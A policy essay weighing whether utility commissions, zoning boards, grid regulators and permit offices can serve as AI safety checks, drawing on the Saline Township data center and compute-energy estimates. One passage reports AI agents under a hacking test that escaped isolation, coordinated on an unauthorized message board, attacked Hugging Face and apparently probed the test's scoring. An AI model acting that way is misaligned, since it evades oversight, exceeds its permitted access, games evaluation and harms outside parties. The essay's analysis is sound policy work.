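# Should Energy and Land Regulators Be Used to Govern AI Safety?

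## The agencies that regulate power and land for AI data centers

Companies are building the largest new data centers mainly to develop and run artificial intelligence. In the United States, a company that wants to build one usually needs approval from a local government for the land, a state environmental agency for exhaust and wetlands, and a state utility commission for the power contract. Federal agencies are also involved at some sites. Some writers and lawmakers want these regulators to use their approvals to make AI safer as well. Others would give that work to a new authority that licenses AI models.

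### Training runs and the harms at issue

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Computers run text, images and other data through it, measure the error in its outputs, adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Developers split the arithmetic among tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. Because the chips must constantly exchange results, it is simplest to put them on one campus with very fast links, though companies can also join several sites with extra engineering. Including its share of servers and cooling, a current chip draws very roughly one to two kilowatts, so a hundred thousand of them need 100 to 200 megawatts, day and night. Cooling alone can take 38 to 40% of a data center's electricity, according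 to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

AI safety policy is concerned with what the finished model can do. One worry is misuse, where someone uses the model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to hack hospitals, banks or power systems. Another is loss of control, where the AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and gets around their attempts to correct it or shut it down. Neither risk depends much on where the model is trained or what powers the computers.

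Piggybacking means using an infrastructure regulator's existing powers to pursue AI safety, a goal it was not created for. Supporters argue that these agencies have leverage because they already exist, their decisions have legal force, and a developer generally has to go to them before turning on any chips. Electricity is also scarce enough that the Congressional Research Service thinks access to a reliable supply may be the main physical constraint on data center expansion. Critics argue that the agencies' staff know tariffs, air pollution and building setbacks, but have no way to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. The agencies' statutes also give them other purposes, and many of them work alongside politicians who badly want the data center built. Critics tend to prefer a licensing authority, whose permission a developer would need before training or releasing a covered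 model. Whether such a body would be more skilled or independent is disputed.

### One campus and its approvals

In the autumn and winter of 2025–26, a township board, a county court, a state environment agency and a utility commission all dealt with the same project, a data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. The developer, Related Digital, is building it on 250 acres of former farmland in a community of 2,277 people. The campus will draw up to 1,383 megawatts, about as much as a million homes, and will be used to train AI models, according to Bridge Michigan.

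The developer, Related Digital, first needed the Saline Township board to rezone the site, and on September 10, 2025 the board voted 4–1 against it. The township treasurer objected that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. Related Digital sued two days later, alleging "exclusionary zoning", which means that a community unreasonably shuts out a legitimate land use. The extracts from its complaint in The Sun Times News cite statute, constitution and common law. The township had no industrial areas, which made the allegation hard to rebut, and lawyers warned the board that the developer could add a claim for damages. On October 15 the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that takes effect as a court's ruling, allowing the campus to go ahead. The township got $4 million for farmland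 preservation, $2 million for a community fund, $8 million for area fire services, a 55-decibel noise limit and a fund for the facility's eventual dismantling.

A board has some room for judgment when it votes on rezoning, but very little once the zoning allows the project. Google's one-gigawatt campus in nearby Van Buren Township came up for final site plan approval in October 2026. WXYZ's *Van Buren Township officials approve plans for controversial Google data center campus* (2026) reports that an official told residents state law requires the planning commission to approve a plan that satisfies the ordinance. Commissioner Jeffrey Jahr also told the meeting that the moral or social applications of AI were outside the commission's legal scope, according to the Belleville Area Independent's *Project Cannoli data center gets the go-ahead during Oct. 14 planning meeting* (2026). The commission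 then approved the plan 5–1.

WOWO's *Michigan township votes unanimously against proposed $10 billion data center* reports that residents at a meeting in Delhi Township, near Lansing, objected to a proposed campus over noise, the view from a lakeside park and the broader consequences of AI. The trustees voted 6–0 to oppose it. But the developers had not yet applied for rezoning, so there was no formal refusal for a court to review, and nobody had to say which objections were legally valid.

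Michigan's environment department, EGLE, handled the air and wetlands permits for Saline. According to EGLE's *FAQ*, it judges an application by whether the proposed activity meets the standards in the state's environmental laws and rules. After it issues a permit, it inspects the site and reviews the operator's reports. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a source that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant needs a major permit, and a source below that amount goes through the state's lighter program. At a campus that buys its electricity from the grid, the main source is the backup diesel generators. Saline has 14, plus a diesel fire pump, and Planet Detroit (2026) put expected nitrogen oxide emissions at 34.86 tons a year, below the major-source threshold of 250. EGLE issued the air permit on January 13, 2026. It had already given the developer a waiver in October to start installing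 the generators at its own risk. Three days after the air permit, EGLE issued the wetlands permit, which let the developer destroy 9.12 acres of wetland in exchange for acquiring 13.68 acres elsewhere in the watershed.

Neither calculation depended on what the computers would do. Air permits would be a much heavier burden on a campus that burns its own gas, such as the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, where the developers plan 4.5 gigawatts of turbines on site. There too, the agency would be measuring tons of pollutant.

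The most money was at stake in the power contract, which DTE Electric, the local utility, signed with Green Chile Ventures, a subsidiary of Oracle. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025), the customer must commit to at least 19 years, compared with five under DTE's general tariff. It must pay for at least 80% of the contracted demand, or about 1,106 megawatts, even if it uses less. If it closes early, it owes up to ten years of those minimum payments. It must also pay for 1,383 megawatts of energy storage.

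The Michigan Public Service Commission had to approve this contract. Its jurisdiction covers the rates and terms on which utilities serve their customers, but not where a data center goes, how the developer builds it or how much water it uses. The commission had announced that it would review the deal for "reasonableness and prudence". Glosser (2026) explains in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* that under prudence, an old doctrine of utility law, an investment is prudent if it was reasonable given what the utility knew when it decided. If approval will not raise rates or the cost of service for customers, Michigan law lets the commission decide without a contested case, the trial-like hearing in which other parties can bring evidence.

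On December 18 the commission found that this condition held and approved the contracts with two main requirements. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile, and in an energy emergency it must cut the campus's supply before anyone else's. DTE accepted in January. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, tried to have the case reopened, but the commission refused in March 2026, giving no explanation at its meeting. The Michigan Attorney General (2026) called the process a secret review of heavily redacted contracts. Dorsey (2026), in *Mich. AG Fights Approval Of DTE-Oracle Data Center Plan*, reported two appeals in April.

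Google's contracts for Van Buren Township did get a contested case, and the commission approved them in October 2026. Commissioner Katherine Peretick told the meeting that the central question was how to protect existing customers, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026). The fuller hearing led to more argument about money, including Nessel's push for a minimum bill of 90% instead of 80%.

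The grid operator is the next level above the utility, and in most of Michigan it is MISO. MISO runs the transmission system and power market across much of the Midwest, and it focuses on reliability, meaning whether there will be enough generation and whether the wires can carry it. Before a new power plant connects to the transmission grid, federal rules require the grid operator to study the risks and identify any upgrades. For a large new customer, the transmission provider or the local utility typically does a study, but no federal standard governed that process as of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the Saline campus, the state commission ordered DTE to use MISO's figures to calculate how much the campus adds to the generating capacity the utility must have available.

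The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, and its basic standard is that rates be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. It does not decide where data centers go, and federal law leaves the siting of most power plants to the states too. According to Glosser, a data center that connects to a regulated utility's network typically triggers state proceedings only. FERC's part grows when the project needs an interstate gas pipeline or a private hydropower dam, or when the data center sits beside a power plant and the parties dispute who pays for transmission. The Energy Secretary proposed federal action on connecting large loads in October 2025, and FERC has since taken up the matter in its orders of 2026. (A new or restarted nuclear plant is a case for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

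Saline is private land. On a federal site, the agency that manages the land also has to authorize the project, and the requirements vary because each agency has its own mission and statutes. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites and planned to invite companies to build AI data centers and power plants there. As a landlord, the government can bargain over terms, which a permit office can't do because it has to approve any project that meets the rules.

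### Utility commissions as indirect AI regulators

Of these agencies, utility commissions have attracted the most interest from people who work on AI policy. The main study, *The Hidden Regulators* by NYU's Center on Technology Policy, draws on interviews with commissioners and staff in 12 states. Its co-author Scott Babwah Brennen told Pluribus News that the commissions are now "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" (*Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*).

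The study finds five types of authority: rulemaking, rate setting, permitting, planning and advising. Rules cover how utilities operate, including how they treat very large customers. Rate setting determines how much of the cost of a new line or power plant the data center pays and how much households pay. Permitting covers the utility's own equipment. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2026), for instance, approved three battery projects for the Saline campus, totaling 332 megawatts. Planning relies on the long-range forecasts that utilities file, and the Michigan commission told DTE to compare its needs with and without Saline in its forecast. Agencies also advise lawmakers, among others, and there is demand for that advice, since Glosser counts 27 states with bills on large loads pending in early 2026.

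The commissions use all five to regulate the utility. The data center is the utility's customer, and the center's study states that commissions do not regulate it directly. At Saline, the commission's order binds DTE, which has a contract with a subsidiary of Oracle. OpenAI, the company that trains the models, is a further step removed.

When Brennen and his colleagues call commissions "regulators of AI", they mean that commissions influence where, how and whether data centers get built, and who pays. That is real power over the industry, but it does not include judging whether a model is safe, and the laws that states are now writing for large loads do not add that role. Idaho's new statute, for example, requires a commission-approved contract for any new load above 50 megawatts. The contract must pass a "no harm" test, which covers financial harm to the utility and its other customers.

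Europe divides these responsibilities in the same way. In Great Britain, Ofgem regulates the energy networks and what they charge, the National Energy System Operator runs the electricity system and manages the queue for transmission connections, and local planning authorities decide whether to permit the building, unless ministers take over the case. In the European Union, each member state has its own energy regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities in Ireland) and its own grid operators, while municipalities or regional authorities usually regulate land use. An EU agency, ACER, coordinates the national regulators.

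### Disclosure, conditions and refusal

Piggybacking can be weak or strong, and the objections to it do not hit every version equally hard.

The weakest version is disclosure. An agency requires the applicant to state who will use the campus and whether they will train frontier models there, and if so, with how much computing power and under what safety plan. The agency then publishes the answers or passes them to someone who can assess them. Its approval does not depend on the answers. This takes little expertise, but the agency does need legal power to ask. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency collect electricity data from data centers and their suppliers. Its sponsors evidently thought that agencies needed clearer authority even to ask about power use.

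An agency can go further and approve a project on conditions, as the Michigan commission did when it required that the campus lose power first in an emergency. A safety condition might allow a campus to connect only if the companies training models there let outside evaluators test the models for dangerous abilities. The agency would have to show that the condition serves a purpose its statute recognizes, and somebody would have to check compliance for as long as the contract runs. Developers can also meet a condition formally without serving its purpose. Michigan, for example, gives large data centers a tax exemption if they use municipal water. Saline's campus was to have its own well, so the township has agreed to take ownership of the campus's water system if the developer asks and the state requires it, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Agrees to Conditional Ownership of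 Data Center Water System*.

The strongest version is refusal, in which the agency withholds power or land permanently or until the developer meets a safety standard. The agency needs a standard it can defend in court, and Saline is a discouraging precedent, though it is only one case. The board's refusal there lasted 35 days, even though it rested on ordinary planning grounds, the master plan and the fire service. A board that refused because the campus might train a dangerous model would face the same kind of lawsuit, with a reason that, by Jahr's account, is outside a planner's job.

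## What these agencies can see and stop in a frontier training run

Supporters of using energy and land regulators to govern AI safety argue that a frontier training run needs a very large site, which needs public permission for its power and land. They say no other public body can block a run before it starts, so anyone who wants a check on dangerous training has to use these agencies, even if the agencies know little about AI.

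The conclusion follows only if each step is true of the runs people worry about. The claim about size is the easiest to check because it requires only arithmetic.

### The electricity behind 10²⁶ operations

Lawmakers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP.

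Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a good run gets about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each one. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the run uses 97 gigawatt-hours. A 20-megawatt site, which can power about 14,000 of these chips, would need roughly 200 days. A one-gigawatt site would need four days if the developer could get 700,000 chips to work on one model, which would be hard.

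These inputs are reasonable, though a little optimistic. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 chip-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. That works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, which would raise the total to about 114 gigawatt-hours. An eight-chip H100 server has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or just under 1.3 per chip, so the assumed 1.4 kilowatts leaves only about 10% for cooling and electrical losses. A modern campus can manage that. In a building where cooling takes 40% of the electricity, the top of the Congressional Research Service's range, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts and the run for about 150 gigawatt-hours. The total also excludes failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a big run.

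Newer chips lower the energy estimate. One from Nvidia's Blackwell generation has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same precision. With the same 40% efficiency and about two kilowatts per chip, a 10²⁶-operation run takes about 56 gigawatt-hours. Training with lower-precision numbers can roughly halve that.

| Power draw of the site | 10²⁶ FLOP, H100 | 10²⁶ FLOP, Blackwell | 10²⁷ FLOP, Blackwell |
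|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 203 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 49 MW | 83 days | 47 days | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 MW | 4 days | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,383 MW (Saline) | 3 days | 1.7 days | 17 days |

Developers have mostly used these gains for bigger runs. A company that wants to do 10²⁷ operations within a couple of months needs several hundred megawatts. With 20 megawatts it would need more than three years, and by then its model would no longer be at the frontier. So the premise about size holds for today's largest runs but not for every run above the legal threshold, and each new generation of chips increases the number of modest sites that can cross it.

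### Why a megawatt threshold finds the campus but not the run

A megawatt threshold measures how fast a site uses energy, while a FLOP threshold counts total computation, so a smaller site can reach the FLOP threshold by running longer. A site that draws 49 megawatts could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in seven weeks without meeting a 50-megawatt definition.

A 50-megawatt threshold also covers steel mills and factories. A data center that answers chatbot queries can draw as much power as one that trains models, and many do both. At full draw, the Saline campus could in principle complete a 10²⁶-operation training run every 40 hours, or more than 200 a year, under approvals it went through once.

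Electricity records would still be useful to a regulator, because energy limits how much computation a campus can do. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power for 30 days uses 720 gigawatt-hours. On Blackwell chips, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or perhaps double with lower precision. Low consumption would be consistent with a developer's claim that a campus had done only small runs. But high consumption could come from one enormous run, fifty medium ones, or a month of serving customers. Two runs of the same size can also produce models with very different abilities, depending on the data and the training methods, neither of which affects the power bill.

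### What grid regulators ask applicants

The current federal effort began on October 23, 2025, when the Energy Department directed FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large loads, which it defined as 20 megawatts or more. The proposal had fourteen principles, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, including uniform study deposits, penalties for applicants who withdraw, and a rule that new customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause. The department wanted to connect data centers faster without making other customers pay for the upgrades.

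FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. It then set aside the idea of a single national rule, at least for now. On June 18, 2026, it issued six "show cause" orders, which told each regional grid operator in its jurisdiction to justify its present rules or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner note that the orders did not themselves change any tariff and do not cover parts of the country outside the six regions.

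FERC's order to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., shows most fully what the commission wants to know. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of 50 megawatts or more and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The applicant, usually the utility that will serve the data center, would submit data on the load's characteristics. It would also disclose any similar request it has pending for the same customer, because developers often file several requests for one project, which inflates demand forecasts. After connection, PJM would receive hourly forecasts and live telemetry. Some sites would also need phasor measurement units, which are sensors fast enough to detect a sudden jump in demand.

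FERC also asked why PJM's rules do not require equipment that lets PJM disconnect a large load remotely, which is the closest thing in the proceeding to an off switch for a data center. But FERC's stated purpose was to keep the transmission system reliable, for example in emergencies that could damage equipment. In the same order, it called itself "a creature of statute" with authority only over what Congress has assigned to it, and it left retail service to the states. An order to disconnect a data center because of the model inside it would need another legal basis.

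One grid body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wants transmission planners to find out whether a site trains AI. NERC writes reliability standards for the grid, which FERC must approve. Its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, says planners should collect information on what a computing facility will be used for, such as AI training, inference (running a finished model), cryptocurrency mining or ordinary storage. If a site has several uses, planners may ask for the percentage of each. They should also review a site again if its owner repurposes it, for instance from mining to AI training.

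NERC's reason is electrical, since different kinds of computing load behave differently when the grid is under strain, and a planner who models them wrongly may not anticipate several campuses disconnecting at once. PJM had such a scare on July 22, 2026, and has since proposed "ride-through" rules that would require large computing loads to stay connected through brief disturbances, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

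The facility-use question is a useful precedent for AI safety because it shows that a planner can ask about AI training as a reliability matter. In its current form, though, it would yield very little. The actions in NERC's alert are voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them. Planners keep the answers, while NERC collects reports on whether they have adopted the practice and gives FERC an anonymized summary. Nobody asks how many operations a training run will take, who is training the model, or what tests the model will undergo.

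NERC has also been preparing binding rules. Its draft criteria in the spring covered computing loads of 20 megawatts or more. In August it raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and split the category into owners and operators, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. The standards described in October in Walton's (2026) *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* also start at 50 megawatts, for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel's (2026) *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* reports that NERC sent a set of proposals to FERC in November.

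The Energy Department started with a 20-megawatt threshold, FERC raised it to 50, and NERC independently made the same change. The higher threshold makes sense for protecting the grid, because smaller loads cause fewer problems, but it exempts a 49-megawatt site that can do a 10²⁶-operation training run in seven weeks. If AI safety rules borrow a threshold from grid engineers, the engineers will still change it for their own reasons.

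The grid operators answered FERC in November. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in one year-long review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the proposals by region. Customers on PJM's new flexible services would have to show that they can cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. They would be suspended from the service for 120 days after a first failure and removed after a second. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, wants to offer a service under which a load drops to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. MISO plans a public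 dashboard of grid upgrades.

If FERC accepts these proposals, some campuses will have the equipment and the contractual duty to cut their power use within minutes. That would make it technically easier to interrupt their power for any reason, but the proposals call for cuts only in response to electricity shortages or prices.

FERC's response to an earlier PJM plan shows how firmly it enforces the boundary between federal and state authority. In August PJM asked to have new loads of 50 megawatts or more cut off first in a shortage if they had not secured their own supply. PJM has no authority over individual sites, so it would have relied on utilities and state governments to make the cuts, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because the curtailment scheme intruded on state jurisdiction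 and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. A grid operator that tried to cut off a campus over AI safety would meet the same objection about state authority, and AI safety is less closely related to its job than managing shortages. States do have this power, and Michigan used it when it made Saline first in line for emergency cuts.

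PJM got to keep its Large Load Registry, which started on October 12. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of power at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Under PJM's August design, each entry lists the site's location, its megawatts and whether it brings its own supply, and PJM shares the entries with the states. The registry may become a decent map of where a very large training run could happen in the region, but it does not record what each site is computing.

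### Approval dates and the Hugging Face attack

Agencies approve a campus's power and land use early, when the data, methods and emergent abilities that can make a training run dangerous mostly don't exist yet. Saline's developer had its zoning, permits and power contract by January 2026, before construction had finished and before anyone could know which models OpenAI would train there. Under PJM's proposed process, the first application window would open in late November 2027, The Vanguard USA reports. With a 12-month study, the first applicants would get their results around the end of 2028 and then wait for any new wires.

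Agencies can sometimes review a site again later. PJM would study any increase over a site's registered baseline, and NERC wants planners to review a campus that grows or changes its use. But a developer that finishes one model and starts training a more dangerous one on the same chips triggers neither review.

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behavior in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. OpenAI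 had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

It is very hard to find a power or land approval that would have caught this attack. The agents ran on models that already existed, so a review of training plans would have come too late. A zoning board would have seen only the building's plans, and an air regulator only its generators. The attack would not have stood out on an electricity meter either. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had eight Blackwell chips to itself, together they would have used 9,600 chips and about 19 megawatts, which is below even the Energy Department's threshold. That estimate is high, because real systems share each chip among many users.

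A disclosure rule would have made OpenAI state that it develops frontier models, which was already well known. A condition requiring developers to let outsiders test their models might not have helped either, since the attack happened during a test. A rule on how to isolate agents during tests could have made a difference, but someone would have had to write it and inspect the isolation while tests were running. A grid connection study would be poorly suited to that work.

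Cutting the power would have required knowing which campus to disconnect, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known that during the three days of the attack. OpenAI itself did not identify its agents until a week after the attack ended, and once it had, it could stop them in software.

Supporters can fairly reply that cutting the power is meant for a different kind of emergency than Hugging Face. If a developer refused to stop a dangerous system, or lost control of the software that was supposed to stop it, a physical disconnection would be valuable because it doesn't depend on the developer's own controls. I think this is the best argument for giving someone legal authority over the power supply. But it is an argument for emergency powers, and has little to do with whether a regulator should review AI safety before approving a substation. Backup power would also make a disconnection less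 effective. At three megawatts each, a common size, Saline's 14 diesel generators could supply 42 megawatts, which is 3% of the campus's demand but more than twice the extravagant estimate for the 1,200 agents.

### Other bodies that receive safety information

The claim that energy and land agencies are the only ones in position can mean that only they can refuse permission in advance, or that only they are able to know what developers are doing. The second is already false.

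California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

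New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 is a third state measure on safety information from frontier developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and bills in Congress would create federal duties. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over the largest models.

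These channels have gaps too, and the Hugging Face attack exposes one. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass also counts. A break-in at a software company that hurts nobody would meet none of these criteria. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents' secret message board might qualify, though a lawyer for the developer could argue that it doesn't. Even so, the Office of Emergency Services has a statutory reason to ask about such an event, which a utility commission lacks.

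Supporters' claim that these agencies can refuse a project holds up better. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. Developers must publish and report information, and can face penalties if they don't. Utility commissions, zoning boards and permit offices can stop a project before the chips are installed, although Saline Township tried and failed. So supporters are right that these agencies have an unusual power, but they can use it to refuse a campus, years before any models are trained there.

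### Splitting sites, moving, and generating power on site

A developer could avoid a safety condition by splitting a training run across sites too small to trigger it. Four 45-megawatt sites, each under the 50-megawatt threshold, could together finish a 10²⁶-operation run on Blackwell chips in about 13 days. Ten such sites would need about seven weeks for 10²⁷ operations. Both estimates assume the developer could link the sites efficiently, and some loss of speed is likely.

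Grid operators already face this problem, because a developer may also split a load to avoid fees or studies. New York's grid operator proposes to count sites together if they are in the same capacity region and within two miles and two electrical buses (connection points on the network) of each other, according to Holland & Knight. That would catch a single campus divided on paper but miss four sites in four counties, which hardly matters for the grid because distant sites strain different power lines. An AI safety rule would have to add up a developer's computing across the whole country, and regulators would have to ask the developer for those figures because no single grid operator has the records.

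A developer that splits a training run across small sites still needs land, a building permit and a power supply for each one. But the split avoids the special review for large loads, and no single decision can then stop the whole run.

Moving the site is simpler, since a refusal in one state leaves the others open, and many of them badly want the investment. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, and most of the state is on a separate grid, ERCOT, whose wholesale power sales are outside FERC's jurisdiction. American energy and land agencies have no authority abroad. The Commerce Department has some, because it can require a license to export advanced AI chips. It is therefore another federal agency that can block some very large sites, and it at least deals with computing hardware.

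On-site power generation has become common enough to worry grid regulators for their own reasons. *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, a Mondaq article by the consultants Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, describes developers who bypass the usual grid connection with off-grid projects. Makholm and Olive expect developers to keep taking varied approaches because they can choose between locations and styles of regulation, and can draw on a competitive network of interstate gas pipelines.

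Many campuses with their own plants keep a grid connection, and FERC is tightening the rules for them. It told grid operators to limit how much of its own generation a large load can subtract when they calculate its transmission charges, according to White & Case, and PJM has proposed a cap of 50 megawatts. A campus with no grid connection avoids those rules, the utility contract, the grid operator's study and any remote disconnection, but it needs a much more demanding air permit than Saline's. A developer who goes off the grid to escape a safety condition from the utility commission would therefore still need a permit from a state environment agency.

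## Ways of tying AI safety to power and land approvals

For a power or land regulator to act on AI safety, someone has to write the requirement into a document, such as a connection form, lease, supply contract or statute. People have drafted or tried something close to each of these. These versions differ in how much they demand of the developer, who would check the developer's answers, and what the developer would lose by refusing.

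### Disclosure with outside checks

Disclosure is the mildest design. Its advocates want a company applying for a very large grid connection to disclose its training plans, who its main customers are, whether the site will do military work, whether foreign customers can use the computers, which security standards apply, and whether the site could keep running on its own generators after the utility cut it off. State agencies can already partly answer the last question because diesel generators usually need air permits. Most of the other disclosures would be new. NERC wants planners to ask whether a site trains AI, but not who its customers are.

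Developers could write anything on such a form, so the advocates also propose outside auditors, who would check the customer records, the logs of computing use and the safety procedures. The utility would wait for a competent authority to certify the site, much as it waits for an electrical inspector before it connects a new house. A developer that failed the audit might still get power, but it could lose its place in the queue, get less capacity than it asked for, or have to accept service that the utility can interrupt.

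Delay would probably hurt developers most. PJM wants to study large loads in one-year cycles, so a developer that missed a cycle because it had no certificate could fall a year behind its competitors. But federal law bans unduly discriminatory transmission terms, so a grid operator would have to explain why it treats a certified campus better than an uncertified one when both strain the grid in the same way.

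Some governments attach public goals to data center connections. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites Ireland, whose grid operator restricted new connections around Dublin, and Singapore, which lifted a moratorium only after introducing strict efficiency standards. But both governments were managing electricity, which energy officials know how to measure.

The advocates list many ways their design could fail. Energy agencies may have no jurisdiction over what computers do, or may not want the job. Policymakers may decide that the danger is too speculative to justify slower grid connections. Lobbying may produce a rule with high thresholds, vague categories, exemptions for established companies and trivial penalties. Developers may move, split up their computing, generate their own power, or describe a training campus as ordinary cloud computing. Officials may use the customer lists for surveillance,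 censorship or favoritism. The advocates also accept that energy regulators cannot assess models, so they want another authority to do it.

NERC's voluntary question about AI training and the rise in the federal grid threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts already provide some evidence for the warning about dilution. Mislabeling is harder to judge because no grid body has yet had to catch an AI company doing it. But one utility has dealt for years with customers who have good reason to misdescribe their computing.

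### Hydro-Québec's rate for blockchain computing

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. In many cryptocurrencies, companies called miners earn new currency by competing to add to this record, which takes enormous numbers of cryptographic calculations. Electricity is their main running cost, so Québec's cheap hydropower attracted them. In 2018 more than 300 companies asked Hydro-Québec, the province's publicly owned utility, for 15,000 megawatts, more than a third of the province's installed capacity, according to The Narwhal's *Bitcoin miners are eating up Canada's electricity*. According to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's new framework for digital currency miners*, the requests later passed 18,000 megawatts, and the utility could not serve applicants in order of arrival without endangering reliability. In April 2019 the Régie de l'énergie, Québec's energy regulator, approved a separate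 class of customers for blockchain computing.

Hydro-Québec's blockchain class starts at 50 kilowatts of installed capacity, roughly the draw of fifteen modern mining machines. Applicants must tell Hydro-Québec about the use before requesting a connection. They must also accept a higher price for all their energy, pay the entire cost of the connection work in advance, and agree to interruptions, according to Hydro-Québec's *Québec’s blockchain industry*. Since 2023, blockchain projects of 50 kilowatts or more have also needed a minister's authorization, whereas other projects need it only from 5 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Centres de données au Québec*. The price, approvals and quality of service a customer gets in Québec therefore already depend on what it intends to compute.

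Hydro-Québec can make a cryptocurrency miner cut its demand to 5% of its peak over the past year, with two hours' notice and for up to 300 hours a year, according to *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026). If nobody answers the utility's call or email, it treats the customer as having refused. Each kilowatt-hour above the 5% limit costs C$1, which Hydro-Québec proposes to raise to C$1.048.

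That price would deter a miner, whose machines earn very little per kilowatt-hour, but it might not deter an AI developer. A one-gigawatt campus that ignored a notice would owe about C$950,000 an hour. The same campus could hold around 500,000 Blackwell chips, which would be worth US$1.5 million an hour if each rented for US$3 an hour. A developer in the last week of an important training run could rationally pay the penalty and keep training. An AI version of the rate would need to be much higher or backed by physical disconnection.

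The category also gives customers a reason to lie. New miners pay about 18.8 Canadian cents a kilowatt-hour, while large customers on the ordinary rate pay about 4.3 cents for energy, so a 10-megawatt mine that runs all year saves almost C$13 million if it is billed at the ordinary rate. Hydro-Québec's main answer is a reclassification rule. According to the French text of its conditions of service, a customer who requested power for another use owes the full cost of the connection work if the utility discovers blockchain computing within five years of first turning on the supply. Energy used for mining without authorization also costs more, and the 2026 proposal would raise that price to 50 cents a kilowatt-hour.

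Hydro-Québec can enforce this more easily than an AI regulator could. Bitcoin miners use chips that do only one kind of calculation, so an inspector inside the building can see what it is for. An inspector at Saline would see the same racks whether OpenAI was training its next model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, the inspector would need the operator's logs and someone who could interpret them. The five-year window would also be too short, because an AI campus with a 19-year power contract may switch between training and serving customers many times, while a mine usually remains a mine.

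A utility can ask what a customer computes and treat one kind of computing differently, as Hydro-Québec does. The company did so to deal with an electricity shortage, and the Régie approved the separate customer class on that basis.

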